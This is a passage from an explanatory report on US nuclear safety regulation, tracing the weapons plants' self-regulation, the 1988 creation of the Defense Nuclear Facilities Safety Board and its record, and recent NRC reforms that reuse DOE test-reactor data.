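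The 1974 Act gave the NRC authority over reactors that demonstrate a design's commercial suitability. DOE treats the reactors in the pilot program as test reactors, which keeps them out of that category. But on 22 October 2026 the NRC announced a final rule to help companies use DOE and military authorizations of "demonstration reactors" when they apply for commercial licenses. If a DOE test is the first step in a commercial application, there is little to distinguish the test reactor from one that demonstrates commercial suitability.

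Nieh told senators in May that the NRC would look at whether data from DOE's fuel tests met its requirements, but would not repeat the tests. When asked how the NRC would check that the data were valid, he did not answer directly, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The final rule drew nearly 140 distinct comments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including two state energy agencies, worried about classified data and about DOE's different standards for risk and containment. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and added a provision confirming that its safety standards had not changed.

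Reviewers can sensibly reuse a measurement if they can see how the engineers made it. Reusing DOE's judgment that the measurement was good enough is riskier. The AEC's regulators often couldn't tell the measurement from the judgment, because the developers controlled most of the research. The NRC has its own research office, so it can check DOE's work if it has enough people and time.

### Fewer people and faster reviews

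The NRC has lost many of those people. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (28 September 2026) reported a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which is friendly to the reforms, gives GAO's headcounts as 2,957 and 2,477, a fall of 16 percent. About 740 people left and 270 joined. The NRC dismissed only four, so this was not a purge, though some people may have retired early because the agency's work had changed so much.

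The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to hire quickly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used them only to give 18 employees a total of $335,000 in bonuses. Reactor companies pay better than the government, and half of the outside organizations that GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff.

Reviews have nonetheless become faster. In September the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after a 14-month review that finished four months ahead of schedule. Capito said in May that the agency had recently completed its fastest second renewal of a reactor license, in nearly half the usual time. Crowell warned at a hearing, reported in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, that the NRC was meeting some of its targets because applications were arriving more or less one at a time. He also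 said that the people who had left were the most experienced and that interns and fellows would replace them.

Most of the officials and outsiders GAO interviewed were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety, according to Freedom Bunker. GAO thought it was too soon to judge whether new methods had made up for the lost staff. In a separate review, GAO (2026) found that the NRC had carried out none of nine priority recommendations from May 2025. One of GAO's concerns was how the NRC uses risk information in its decisions.

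Nobody can yet say whether faster reviews have made reactors less safe, because most of the reactors are unbuilt and a mistake in a review may take decades to show up. Internal checks could catch some mistakes sooner, but the White House has proposed cutting the budget of the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which investigated Davis-Besse, by 24 percent in 2027. That office lists reforming regulation "while Ensuring Regulatory Integrity" first among the NRC's challenges.

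### Which parts of the AEC have returned

DOE both promotes the test reactors and judges their safety, so one agency again holds both roles. It picks the companies, writes the safety rules, approves the reactors and celebrates when they start. A company still needs an NRC license to sell power from a commercial plant, so the roles are combined only for the first stage of a reactor's development.

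The change at the NRC is smaller. Its commissioners have no reactors to build or development budget to protect, and they can still refuse a license. But if the president can dismiss them at will, the NRC and DOE begin to resemble the AEC's regulatory and development staffs after 1961, which were separate but reported to the same commissioners. The president is now in the position of those commissioners, with a reactor program to deliver and authority over the people who judge it. The NRC is still stronger than the AEC's regulators were, because it has its own budget, research staff and legal authority to issue licenses. Those advantages will matter most when an applicant submits a DOE-approved design and the staff think the data are inadequate but the 18-month deadline is close.

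## The weapons plants without outside oversight, 1946–1988

DOE's authority over private test reactors is new, but DOE and its predecessors judged the safety of the government's own weapons plants for more than forty years. Congress left those plants out of the 1974 split, so the officials who had to deliver plutonium and warheads continued to decide how safely contractors should make them. At its largest, the weapons complex had about sixteen major installations in about a dozen states. One installation, Hanford, covered nearly 600 square miles and produced 64 metric tons of plutonium.

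### Orders, contracts and production targets

The AEC's staff could change the safety orders in the weapons contracts without asking for public comment. Offenhauer traces much of the later gap between civilian and military safety standards to licensing. A reactor's neighbors could contest its license, so the civilian regulators needed written standards they could defend in a hearing or in court. They published criteria for choosing reactor sites in 1962, and binding rules on other subjects followed. The weapons staff faced no such challenges and felt less urgency about writing orders. Contractors used their own judgment where no order existed.

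The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also reviewed the weapons reactors, but the AEC could ignore its advice. In the late 1950s the committee called containment "essential" for the N Reactor, a new plutonium reactor at Hanford, but the AEC built the reactor without it. In 1975 the committee moved to the NRC, where it worked almost entirely on civilian plants. Because of the 1974 split, the weapons reactors lost one of the few reviews they had from people outside the production program.

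Safety rules for DOE's reactors and commercial ones diverged further after Three Mile Island. In 1981 a DOE panel under John Crawford, a former deputy manager of the Navy's reactor program, reported that headquarters had not updated its policies to reflect the NRC's new requirements. It also found that DOE lagged behind the industry in setting clear rules for choosing and training reactor operators. By then the government wanted more warheads. President Reagan's 1985 budget provided about twice as much for nuclear weapons as President Carter's last one. A member of the Board's staff later recalled that busy plants concentrated on production and put off maintenance, upgrades and scrap processing.

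### The Rocky Flats fires

The Rocky Flats plant, about sixteen miles from Denver, made plutonium parts for warheads. Dow Chemical ran it for the AEC. Plutonium scraps can ignite on their own in air, so workers handled the metal through gloves fixed to sealed boxes. On 11 September 1957 plutonium ignited in one of these boxes. The fire spread to the building's exhaust filters, which were also flammable, and plutonium escaped through the stack. Officials told the newspapers that there had been no significant contamination.

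A larger fire broke out in another building on 11 May 1969 and spread along lines of connected boxes. Dow had added tons of combustible shielding to protect workers from radiation, which made the fire hazard worse. Firefighters used water even though it could have set off a chain reaction in the plutonium, and they stopped the fire before it burned through the roof. The AEC had known since 1957 that flammable materials around plutonium were dangerous, but the building's production areas still lacked automatic sprinklers.

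Witnesses told Congress in 1987 that the 1969 fire had caused major releases. Later studies for the state of Colorado found that the 1957 fire had released far more, because most of the filters held in 1969. Drums of contaminated oil that Dow stored outdoors had also leaked for years, and the studies found that they spread more plutonium outside the plant than the 1969 fire did. Edward Martell, a chemist who worked nearby, discovered the contamination by testing the soil himself after the plant's managers declined to test it.

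### Releases at Hanford and Fernald

Hanford's workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract its plutonium. This released radioactive iodine, which passes through cows into milk and collects in the thyroid gland. The most important form, iodine-131, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so operators could prevent most of the release by letting the fuel sit for a few months before dissolving it. In 1945 the Army was in too much of a hurry to wait that long. A federal study in the 1990s estimated that Hanford released roughly 730,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1951, most of it before the AEC took over. By comparison, the accident at Three Mile Island released about 15 curies of iodine-131.

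Operators later waited longer and installed filters, so self-regulation did reduce the danger. But in December 1949 they deliberately dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about sixteen days, because the military wanted to test instruments for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. They released around 8,000 curies without warning the neighbors. A federal health study published in 2002 found no link between estimated doses and thyroid disease among people who had been children nearby, though the dose estimates were uncertain.

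Hanford also stored millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid in underground tanks. In 1973, twenty-five years after the AEC's safety panel warned about such storage, one tank leaked 115,000 gallons over about seven weeks. Workers had recorded the falling level, but nobody acted on the readings. In the 1980s Robert Alvarez, an environmental activist who joined Senator John Glenn's staff, worried that hydrogen could build up in the tanks and explode. A waste tank at the Soviet Mayak plant had already exploded in 1957, forcing about 11,000 people to leave.

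At Fernald, Ohio, contractors processed uranium for the weapons reactors. In late 1984, DOE disclosed that the ventilation system had released excessive uranium dust over three months. Glenn, who represented Ohio, began investigating the next year. His hearings revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley over three decades. The plant's managers could not account for another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride, and nobody had precisely identified the waste in about 200,000 barrels and canisters. In October 1988, the governor of Ohio demanded that DOE close the plant for good (Physics Today, 1988).

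### The Savannah River reactors

Du Pont ran five reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, to make plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's power. Between 1979 and 1986, four of them ran at power levels that a Senate committee later judged "substantially higher" than their emergency cooling could handle. In 1972, outsiders had forced the AEC to defend its emergency cooling rules for civilian reactors at a hearing. Savannah River had no such hearing, and DOE started to reduce the power only in late 1986, while a Senate committee and an outside panel of experts were examining the reactors.

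Smaller lapses also took years to become public. Plutonium built up beyond safety limits four times between 1983 and 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). The amounts were well below what could have caught fire, but the public learned of them only because a newspaper requested the records. In October 1987 engineers removed a visibly cracked cooling pipe from one of the reactors. They did not check it for other cracks until the following March, when they found several, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Cracks Found in Arms Reactor Pipe*.

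According to Physics Today, operators restarting the P Reactor in August 1988 kept adjusting it after it began to behave unexpectedly. The three reactors still in service were then shut down. In *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C.*, GAO's Peach (1988) took the start-up as evidence of wider weaknesses in how DOE supervised its contractor.

At the same hearing, on 30 September 1988, Congress released a Du Pont supervisor's 1985 memo listing thirty incidents at the reactors since 1957. In one, fuel rods melted, and in another a chain reaction nearly went out of control (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*). DOE said it had not known about the incidents, but within days it admitted that Du Pont had reported them to both DOE and the AEC (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). DOE's leaders therefore either did not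 know what was in their own files or did not want to say.

### What officials knew, and the cleanup bill

Officials knew about most of these problems long before the public did. They also knew long before the public about mercury at the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, which had lost to the environment or could not account for about 2.4 million pounds, and about the Trumble report, a 1966 study that called for major safety reforms.

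| Problem | Known inside the program | Known to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine from Hanford | From the 1940s | 1986, when DOE released thousands of pages of records |
| Leaking drums at Rocky Flats | By the early 1960s | 1970 |
| Mercury at Y-12 | 1977 at the latest | 1983 |
| Uranium from Fernald | For decades, as DOE officials told Congress in 1988 | 1984–88 |
| Reactor incidents at Savannah River | As they happened | 1988 |
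| The Trumble report | 1966 | 1987 |

Ignorance of the leaks and accidents therefore explains little of the delay in dealing with them. Officials knew less about how much harm the leaks and accidents had done. Du Pont found more leukemia than expected among its Savannah River workers, and a panel from the Centers for Disease Control learned of this in 1983. But DOE controlled most research on the health of its workers, and some witnesses before Congress did not trust its figures, whether they showed harm or not.

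By the end of the 1980s there was contamination at "virtually every facility", according to the National Research Council's *The Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1989), as quoted by Offenhauer. At many of them, some of it had spread off-site. In 1989 James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, estimated that cleanup, repairs and construction would cost between $100 billion and $200 billion over several decades. In recent years DOE has put the cost of the remaining cleanup alone above $500 billion in its accounts.

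Self-regulation explains only part of this bill. Private chemical companies also dumped waste freely before the environmental laws of the 1970s. Weapons plants produce far more liquid waste than power reactors, so comparing them with the licensed industry is unfair to the plants. Secrecy and the arms race would have put pressure on an outside regulator too. The stronger evidence against self-regulation is how long known problems lasted. DOE resisted the environmental laws after private companies had to obey them, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its plants. A federal judge rejected that argument in 1984 in a lawsuit over Y-12. After that, outside agencies could regulate hazardous chemical waste at the plants, but DOE still judged nuclear safety itself.

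### Why Congress acted when it did

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and its burning core spread radioactivity across Europe. The American reactor most like Chernobyl's was the N Reactor. Both used graphite to slow neutrons, and neither had the kind of containment that American power plants had. The N Reactor was also 23 years old and had been designed to last 20. DOE shut it for safety improvements in January 1987 and decided the next year not to restart it.

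John Herrington, the Secretary of Energy, asked the National Academies of Sciences and Engineering to examine eleven of his department's larger reactors. The National Research Council's *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987) covers four of them, the N Reactor and three at Savannah River. The council's committee found that these reactors were not unstable in the way Chernobyl's was, but that neither the department nor its contractors fully understood how the reactors would behave in a severe accident, including some accidents that civilian plants had to be able to withstand. The committee also doubted that the filters the reactors had in place of containment would hold back enough radioactivity.

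The committee criticized management most harshly. It described "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors" and found that DOE relied on them almost entirely to identify safety problems, partly because they had more technical expertise than its staff. The AEC had faced the same problem in the 1940s, and it had persisted since. DOE officials acknowledged many of the shortcomings at a news conference, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

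GAO had been recommending more independent oversight for years. It produced 21 reports on the weapons complex between 1979 and 1987, many of them for Glenn, and argued that DOE would keep putting production ahead of safety in its budget as long as it oversaw itself. GAO (1986) examined safety analyses at eight facilities and urged DOE to finish them for every high-hazard plant. DOE said it had done so by September 1987. The department could evidently carry out a specific recommendation, but that left open who would identify new problems.

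The arms race was also slowing. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed deep cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986 and signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. Herrington said the country was "awash in plutonium". The slowing arms race and the plutonium surplus weakened the argument that production could not wait for repairs, although weapons still needed tritium, which decays by about 5 percent a year and came only from Savannah River.

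Chernobyl best explains the timing, because GAO's similar warnings had led to no law in the seven years before the accident. But someone in Congress still had to write a bill. Democrats won control of the Senate in the 1986 elections, and in January 1987 Glenn became chairman of its Governmental Affairs Committee. He already had evidence from Fernald and a staff who knew the subject.

### DOE's own reforms

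Herrington had begun reforms before Chernobyl. In 1985 a review he had ordered called DOE's environmental, safety and health work "a disgrace" and reported that senior managers ignored the safety staff except in a crisis. That September he put the safety staff's scattered offices under a new assistant secretary, separate from the one who ran weapons production. He also ordered technical appraisals of all high-hazard facilities and had officials begin releasing old records. In 1987 he created an advisory committee of fifteen experts, mostly from outside DOE, under John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC.

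These were serious changes, and GAO had asked in 1983 for a stronger safety office. DOE's defenders also pointed to low injury rates and to a decline in workers' radiation doses since 1974. Those figures are good evidence about everyday safety but are of little use for estimating the risk of a rare disaster such as a reactor meltdown.

Congress still wanted more independent oversight, because the new safety office and the production office both answered to Herrington. The AEC had tried the same arrangement with its civilian regulators in 1961. Herrington also chose the members of the Ahearne committee, and a later secretary could abolish it or ignore its advice. Witnesses reminded Congress that the N Reactor had no containment and that the Trumble report was unpublished.

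The attempt to restart the P Reactor suggests that the safety office had limited influence even after the reforms. In the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Savannah River*, a former investigator for Glenn's committee recalls that weapons managers who wanted to resume tritium production tried to thwart the safety experts DOE had recruited from the NRC and the Navy. The Alliance campaigns against the weapons program, so its account is partisan. Still, the reactors stayed shut, which suggests that the experts had some effect.

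### An adviser instead of a regulator

By May 1987 DOE had accepted that it needed permanent independent oversight, so Congress mostly argued about how much power the overseer should have. One House bill would have put the weapons plants under the NRC. The NRC did not want this role, saying that it lacked the resources, had no experience with weapons production, and valued the separation between civilian and military uses of atomic energy. Representative Norman Dicks of Washington, Hanford's home state, proposed a new agency whose head could set limits on radioactive emissions and suspend work at a plant that did not reasonably protect the public.

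Glenn's bill, introduced on 23 April 1987, was milder. It proposed a board of three experts, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who could investigate, subpoena witnesses and publish recommendations. The board could not shut down a plant, but critics read one provision as requiring the Secretary of Energy to get the president's agreement before rejecting certain recommendations.

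The Senate Armed Services Committee, which had authority over the weapons program, took up the bill that autumn. DOE and Pentagon officials feared that a board with too much power could stop production in the name of safety and leave the country, as some of them put it, "unilaterally disarming". The committee also worried that the board could control the program indirectly. Almost everything in the old plants fell short of modern standards, so a board that demanded every possible improvement could use up the money for replacing them. Citizens' groups might also sue to make the board use its full powers.

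These fears had some basis, since a board responsible only for safety would have no reason to consider the need for warheads. But self-regulation had not protected production either. By the time the law passed, the N Reactor and the Savannah River reactors were closed. A week later DOE closed a plutonium building at Rocky Flats after an incident there. Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats* reports that three people were exposed to radioactive material in the incident. No regulator had ordered any of these shutdowns. Years of deferred repairs and poor supervision had left the plants in a condition that even DOE could no longer defend.

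DOE argued that a board without binding power could still be effective, because a secretary who had to answer its advice in public could not easily ignore it. Glenn doubted this, since much of what the board and DOE needed to discuss was classified. He wanted the president's review so that a secretary's refusal would not be final.

The committee kept most of Glenn's structure but limited the president's role mainly to urgent dangers and to cases where the budget or the need for warheads made a recommendation impracticable. It adopted the NRC's standard of adequate protection, but the final law also required the Board to consider technical and economic feasibility in its recommendations, while the NRC must ignore cost when it applies that standard. Most environmental cleanup stayed outside the Board's authority, on the grounds that other agencies already regulated it. Congress enlarged the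 Board to five members and specified that its reviews could not delay construction of a new plant.

Congress passed these provisions as part of the annual defense bill, which Reagan signed on 29 September 1988. The hearing that disclosed the thirty Savannah River incidents took place the next day, too late to affect the Board's powers. In 1989 Representative David Skaggs of Colorado, whose district included Rocky Flats, proposed giving the Board power to enforce its decisions, but Congress kept its role advisory.

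## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: powers and results

The advisory Board that Congress had settled on in 1988 began work in October 1989. One of the first members was John Crawford, who had led the critical 1981 review of DOE's reactors.

### Members, staff and powers

The president nominates the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's five members for staggered five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. The *Board Enabling Legislation* requires them to be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety" and allows no more than three from one party. They may not work for DOE or its contractors or have significant financial ties to either. Three members make a quorum, which the Board has lacked since 2025.

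The Board had about 110 staff in 2025, according to GAO, and about 65 percent of them had technical jobs. They oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors work at Hanford, Los Alamos, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart warheads. Engineers monitor the other five sites remotely and report on them monthly. Congress first capped the staff at 100, raised the cap to 150 in 1991, and lowered it to 130 in 2015.

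The Board has strong powers to gather information. DOE must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and records. The Board can hold public hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. It can also impose reporting requirements, which the U.S. Code makes binding on the Secretary, but it cannot use them to force DOE to change anything at a plant.

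The Board does most of its work through letters. It sent DOE 20 letters about safety issues in fiscal year 2024, and half included a reporting requirement. One concerned a plutonium plant planned for Savannah River. Its designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and get out before they received any radiation dose. The Board pointed out that DOE's other plutonium plants did not rely on that assumption and asked for a written explanation.

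The Board has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves or over the Navy's reactors. It must review the design of every new weapons plant, but its reviews are not allowed to delay construction. Since 2013, the Board's mission in law has described the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the plants. Congress ended that combination of roles for civilian reactors in 1974.

### A recommendation from draft to closure

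The Board uses formal recommendations for its most serious concerns. Recommendation 2020-1 asked DOE to strengthen its nuclear safety rules, including those for aging buildings and for approving contractors' safety documents. The table compares the legal time limits, from the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* and the section after it, with the dates in DOE's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements*.

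| Step | Time the law allows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Board sends the recommendation | At least 30 days after sending DOE a draft | 21 February 2020 |
| The Secretary accepts or rejects it | 45 days after publication, plus up to 45 more if the Board agrees | 11 June 2020, the last permitted day |
| The Board reaffirms or revises what the Secretary rejected | No limit | 1 June 2021 |
| The Secretary makes a final decision | 30 days | 8 September 2021, about ten weeks late |
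| The Secretary sends an implementation plan | 90 days after publishing the decision, plus up to 45 more | 27 June 2022, about twelve weeks late |
| DOE completes the plan | One year, or DOE must explain the delay to Congress | Unfinished in July 2026 |

Congress added the draft stage in 2013 so that DOE could comment before the Board finalized a recommendation. The public gets 30 days to comment on the final recommendation and another 30 to comment on the Secretary's response. The published versions omit classified information.

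If the Secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the Board must reaffirm or revise it, and the Secretary must then decide again. The Secretary has to publish the final decision with the reasons for it and send both to six congressional committees. DOE must have rejected at least part of Recommendation 2020-1 in June 2020, because the law calls for a second decision only after a rejection. The Board took almost a year to reply, so DOE did not cause all of the delay.

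After accepting a recommendation, the Secretary can still decide that DOE can't afford it, or that it would prevent DOE from meeting the yearly requirements for the weapons stockpile. The Secretary must then report that decision to the president and the committees.

If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it sends its recommendation to the president and the Secretary of Energy at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy gives the president an opinion on the recommendation, and the president decides whether to accept it. The president must promptly tell Congress the decision and the reasons for it, but the law sets no specific deadline.

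The law does not define when a recommendation is complete. In practice, DOE sends the Board evidence that it has carried out its plan, and the Board closes the recommendation when it considers the safety problem resolved. Under its written closure policy, the Board makes this decision rather than DOE, even though the Board's role is advisory.

### Why the Secretary might follow advice he can refuse

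In the Board's first two decades, every Secretary of Energy accepted every formal recommendation it made. Offenhauer attributes this partly to the required sequence of answers and deadlines and partly to its members' reputation.

As DOE argued before the Board existed, a Secretary who must respond publicly to advice can't easily ignore it. If he rejects a warning and the accident it described later happens, investigators will read his reasons. The congressional committees that receive a rejection also control DOE's budget, and they could give the plants a real regulator. A sensible Secretary might accept much of the Board's advice to avoid that.

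These pressures depend on people paying attention, so they are weaker when the details are classified, as Glenn had warned, or when the committees care more about warheads than about safety. They also apply mostly to outright refusal. The Secretary faces no fine for missing a deadline, and a late implementation plan rarely makes the news. A Secretary who dislikes a recommendation may therefore do better to accept it and move slowly, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of the Board's influence.

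### The restart reviews

The Board's first big test was DOE's effort to restart the plants it had closed in 1988 and 1989. At Savannah River, DOE wanted to run its reactors again to make tritium. The Board's first recommendation, in February 1990, was about training the reactor operators. Another, in 1991, was about how much power the K Reactor should be allowed to produce, a question unresolved since the 1980s.

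In December 1991, while DOE was preparing the K Reactor for restart, a heat exchanger leaked about 150 gallons of water containing tritium, and some of it reached the Savannah River. The reactor ran briefly in 1992. DOE put it on standby the next year because the shrinking arsenal needed less tritium, and never ran it again. The Board's reviews probably made the restart safer, but the reactor ran too briefly to provide much evidence of that.

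At Rocky Flats, DOE had hoped to resume plutonium work within months. The Board asked for a systematic review of each building's readiness by people experienced enough to judge it. It also asked DOE to deal with the plutonium dust that had collected in the ventilation ducts. DOE estimated that the ducts held about 62 pounds of plutonium. If enough plutonium gathers in one place, it can start a chain reaction, and the ducts were not designed to hold any.

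A December 1991 law made the restart of plutonium work at Rocky Flats depend on whether the Board was satisfied with DOE's answers to its recommendations. This gave the Board, otherwise an adviser, something close to a regulator's veto at this one plant. A laboratory building reopened in 1992, but by then President George H. W. Bush had canceled the warhead the plant was supposed to supply, and Rocky Flats never returned to full production.

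DOE changed its practice after these reviews and now requires a formal readiness review before a hazardous nuclear facility starts up or restarts after a long shutdown. Still, the Board had unusually favorable conditions. Congress was angry about Rocky Flats, and the Cold War was ending, so a delay mattered much less to the military than it would have a few years earlier.

### Recommendation 94-1 and the leftover plutonium

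When production stopped, workers left a great deal of nuclear material where it was, including plutonium in tanks of acid and in containers meant for temporary storage. At Hanford, about 2,100 tons of used reactor fuel was corroding in two pools of water near the Columbia River. These conditions were not an immediate emergency, but they were all getting worse.

In May 1994 the Board recommended that DOE deal with the most dangerous materials within two to three years and put the rest of the plutonium into safe long-term storage within eight. DOE accepted the recommendation and wrote a plan, but missed many of its deadlines. In January 2000 the Board issued Recommendation 2000-1, which covered largely the same work.

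DOE removed the plutonium from Rocky Flats in 2003, and Hanford's workers finished moving the fuel out of the pools in 2004. But Recommendation 2000-1 was still open in January 2009. The Board closed it in December of that year or a later one, when 47 of the 50 commitments in DOE's plan were apparently complete, according to the trade reporter Kenneth Fletcher. By then the work had taken more than fifteen years.

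This is probably the most valuable thing the Board has done, and the best example of acceptance without completion. Some delay was inevitable because nobody had a finished method for some of these materials, and DOE needed money from Congress for all of them. The Board could not make DOE go faster, but it could keep the unfinished work on a public list until it was done, which no one had done for the Hanford waste tanks between 1948 and 1973.

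### Earthquakes at Los Alamos

The plutonium building at Los Alamos opened in 1978 and is the country's main site for making pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. In 2007 geologists concluded that an earthquake there could shake the ground considerably harder than the building's designers had assumed. A strong earthquake could topple equipment, start a fire and damage the systems meant to contain the smoke.

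The Board warned in Recommendation 2009-2 that the dose to a person at the edge of the site could be more than 100 times DOE's guideline of 25 rem. DOE accepted the recommendation and removed flammable materials, reduced the amount of plutonium at risk, anchored equipment and strengthened parts of the structure. These steps lower the risk even if the original calculation, which combined several pessimistic assumptions, overstated the dose.

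The Board has since closed the recommendation. But in 2022 DOE dropped a planned ventilation upgrade that would have kept filtering the building's air after a severe earthquake. It decided instead to rely on the building itself to hold in most of the plutonium. DOE was free to choose this cheaper option, and the Board could only object by letter. The NRC could have made the upgrade a condition of a license.

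### Recommendation 2019-1 at Pantex

Workers at Pantex handle conventional explosives and plutonium in the same room, so a dropped tool or a falling piece of ceiling could in principle set off an explosion that scatters plutonium. In February 2019 the Board told DOE that the plant lacked adequate safeguards against some accidents of this kind, even though its own safety analyses had identified those accidents.

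DOE accepted the recommendation. Its weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), reported in January 2024 that it had finished all 69 actions in its plan. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) credits the recommendation with new ceilings in rooms where workers build and take apart weapons, and with new controls to prevent accidental detonations.

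The Board waited for NNSA to check whether the changes had worked, then closed the recommendation on 30 January 2025, almost six years after the process began. Closure meant that DOE had done enough to end the formal process. The Board told NNSA that some safety problems remained in its work on the B61 bomb, and it kept pressing about them by letter.

### The refusal at Savannah River

On 11 June 2019 the Board issued Recommendation 2019-2, about the buildings at Savannah River where workers put tritium into containers for warheads. DOE's calculations showed that in some accidents a worker could receive more than 6,000 rem. Without treatment, a dose of about 400 to 500 rem received all at once kills roughly half of the people exposed. The Board recommended immediate measures to reduce the danger, better long-term safeguards, and a check on whether the site could find and treat victims quickly.

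NNSA's administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, rejected the recommendation on the Secretary's behalf on 10 September. In her letter, reprinted in the Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Recommendation 2019-2 of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2019), she argued that DOE was already doing what the Board wanted. She wrote that it had reduced the amount of tritium at risk, was revising its safety analysis, and planned a new building that could withstand earthquakes. DOE also considered the calculations extremely cautious because they assumed that several buildings released all of their tritium within 20 minutes and that nobody tried to get away.

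The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) reaffirmed its advice on 5 December. It found that DOE's plans would not reduce the risk enough even if DOE completed them all. Some were the contractor's plans, which DOE had not committed to, and the new building was more than a decade away. The Board also objected that DOE was relying partly on "uncredited" controls. A control is credited when the formal safety analysis depends on it, so the operator has to maintain and test it to a higher standard. According to the Board, DOE did not dispute the technical analysis and disagreed only about what counted as adequate protection.

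The Board's chairman, Bruce Hamilton, voted against reaffirming the recommendation, which he called unnecessary (Hamilton (2019), in *RFBA by Board Member Roberson to send Recommendation 2019-2 Reaffirmation Letter*). His vote gives DOE's position some support, since he had access to the same analysis and was not responsible for delivering tritium. But under DOE's own rules, a calculated dose far below 6,000 rem is a reason for credited controls. If DOE thought its calculations were too pessimistic, it could have corrected them, which would have been easier to defend than keeping them and not following the rules.

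The Board suspected that DOE had refused because the people in danger were mostly workers, whom a DOE order had tried to exclude from the Board's oversight. On 20 December 2019 Congress changed the law to say explicitly that the Board's mission includes workers' safety. Two weeks later the National Nuclear Security Administration confirmed the refusal, which its *Notice of Availability of the Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final* (2020) describes as "full non-acceptance".

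DOE published its reasons and reported to Congress, as the law required. The refusal did not stop the improvements DOE had already planned, but it freed DOE from having to write an implementation plan, so outsiders had no official list of promises and dates to check its progress against. The Board's staff still evaluated the improvements in June 2020 and criticized what DOE had done so far, according to SRS Watch, a group that campaigns against weapons work at the site.

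### Slow answers and warnings by letter

By contrast, DOE had completed 11 of the 17 milestones in its plan for Recommendation 2020-1 by September 2024, and it then postponed three of the remaining deliverables. In July 2026, Patricia Lee (2026), the Board's only remaining member, told Congress that DOE had met none of the commitments under open recommendations that were due or overdue during her reporting period. DOE had also answered only three of the Board's reporting requirements in that period, compared with 13 in fiscal year 2025.

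Recommendation 2023-1, issued in January 2024, is also open. The Board had found that Los Alamos was moving radioactive material around its site without analyzing some obvious accidents, such as a truck going off a steep cliff. DOE issued its plan, with six deliverables, that October.

The Board can write a letter more quickly than a recommendation, but DOE can more easily set a letter aside. In 2024 the Board wrote to DOE about faults at the underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Unlike a recommendation, the letter did not oblige the Secretary to accept or reject it publicly, and it did not automatically require an implementation plan. The Board can attach a reporting requirement to a letter, but DOE only has to reply to satisfy it.

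Letters can still work well when the repair is cheap. In August 2024, after finding large lithium-ion batteries in a new backup power system at another Nevada facility, the Board asked how DOE would control the fire risk. DOE had no requirements or guidance for such batteries. It issued guidance in February 2025 and made the facility safer.

The Board has also carried lessons from one plant to another. In 2016 it noticed that fire sprinklers at Los Alamos had cast-iron fittings, which tend to break in earthquakes. It later found the same fittings in new sprinklers at Pantex, and in April 2024 it advised DOE to warn every site. DOE did so in January 2025. When the Board then asked about other projects, NNSA found cast-iron fittings in the design for the new plutonium plant at Savannah River, and the contractors removed them from the design before installation. The NRC had no routine for this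 kind of learning before Three Mile Island. Still, the warning took almost nine years to get from Los Alamos to the rest of the complex.

### How many recommendations DOE has completed

The Department of Energy's *Board Recommendations* lists 63 formal recommendations that the Board issued between 1990 and July 2026. The Board had closed 60 of them, and three (2019-2, 2020-1 and 2023-1) remained open. Almost half of the 63 date from the first five years. Many contain several requests, and the first 50 contained 227 requests in total.

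SRS Watch called DOE's refusal of Recommendation 2019-2 the first in the Board's history. That fits Offenhauer's record of DOE accepting recommendations up to 2009, and the Board has since closed every recommendation it made between 2009 and 2019. On this evidence, DOE has rejected one recommendation completely and at least one other in part.

DOE's record of 60 closures looks weaker when timing is considered. By law, DOE is supposed to carry out a plan within a year, but it often takes much longer. By the end of 2007, DOE had accepted all 49 recommendations issued up to then, but 13 were still open. DOE's list does not give closing dates, so we can't use it to calculate an average time to closure, but the timing of some individual cases is clear.

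| Recommendation | Subject | Time from issue to closure |
|---|---|---|
| 2000-1 | Stabilizing leftover nuclear materials | Almost ten years or more |
| 2000-2 | Condition of vital safety systems | More than seven years |
| 2019-1 | Accidents without safeguards at Pantex | Almost six years |
| 2019-2 | Tritium buildings at Savannah River | Open after seven years |
| 2020-1 | DOE's nuclear safety rules | Open after six years |

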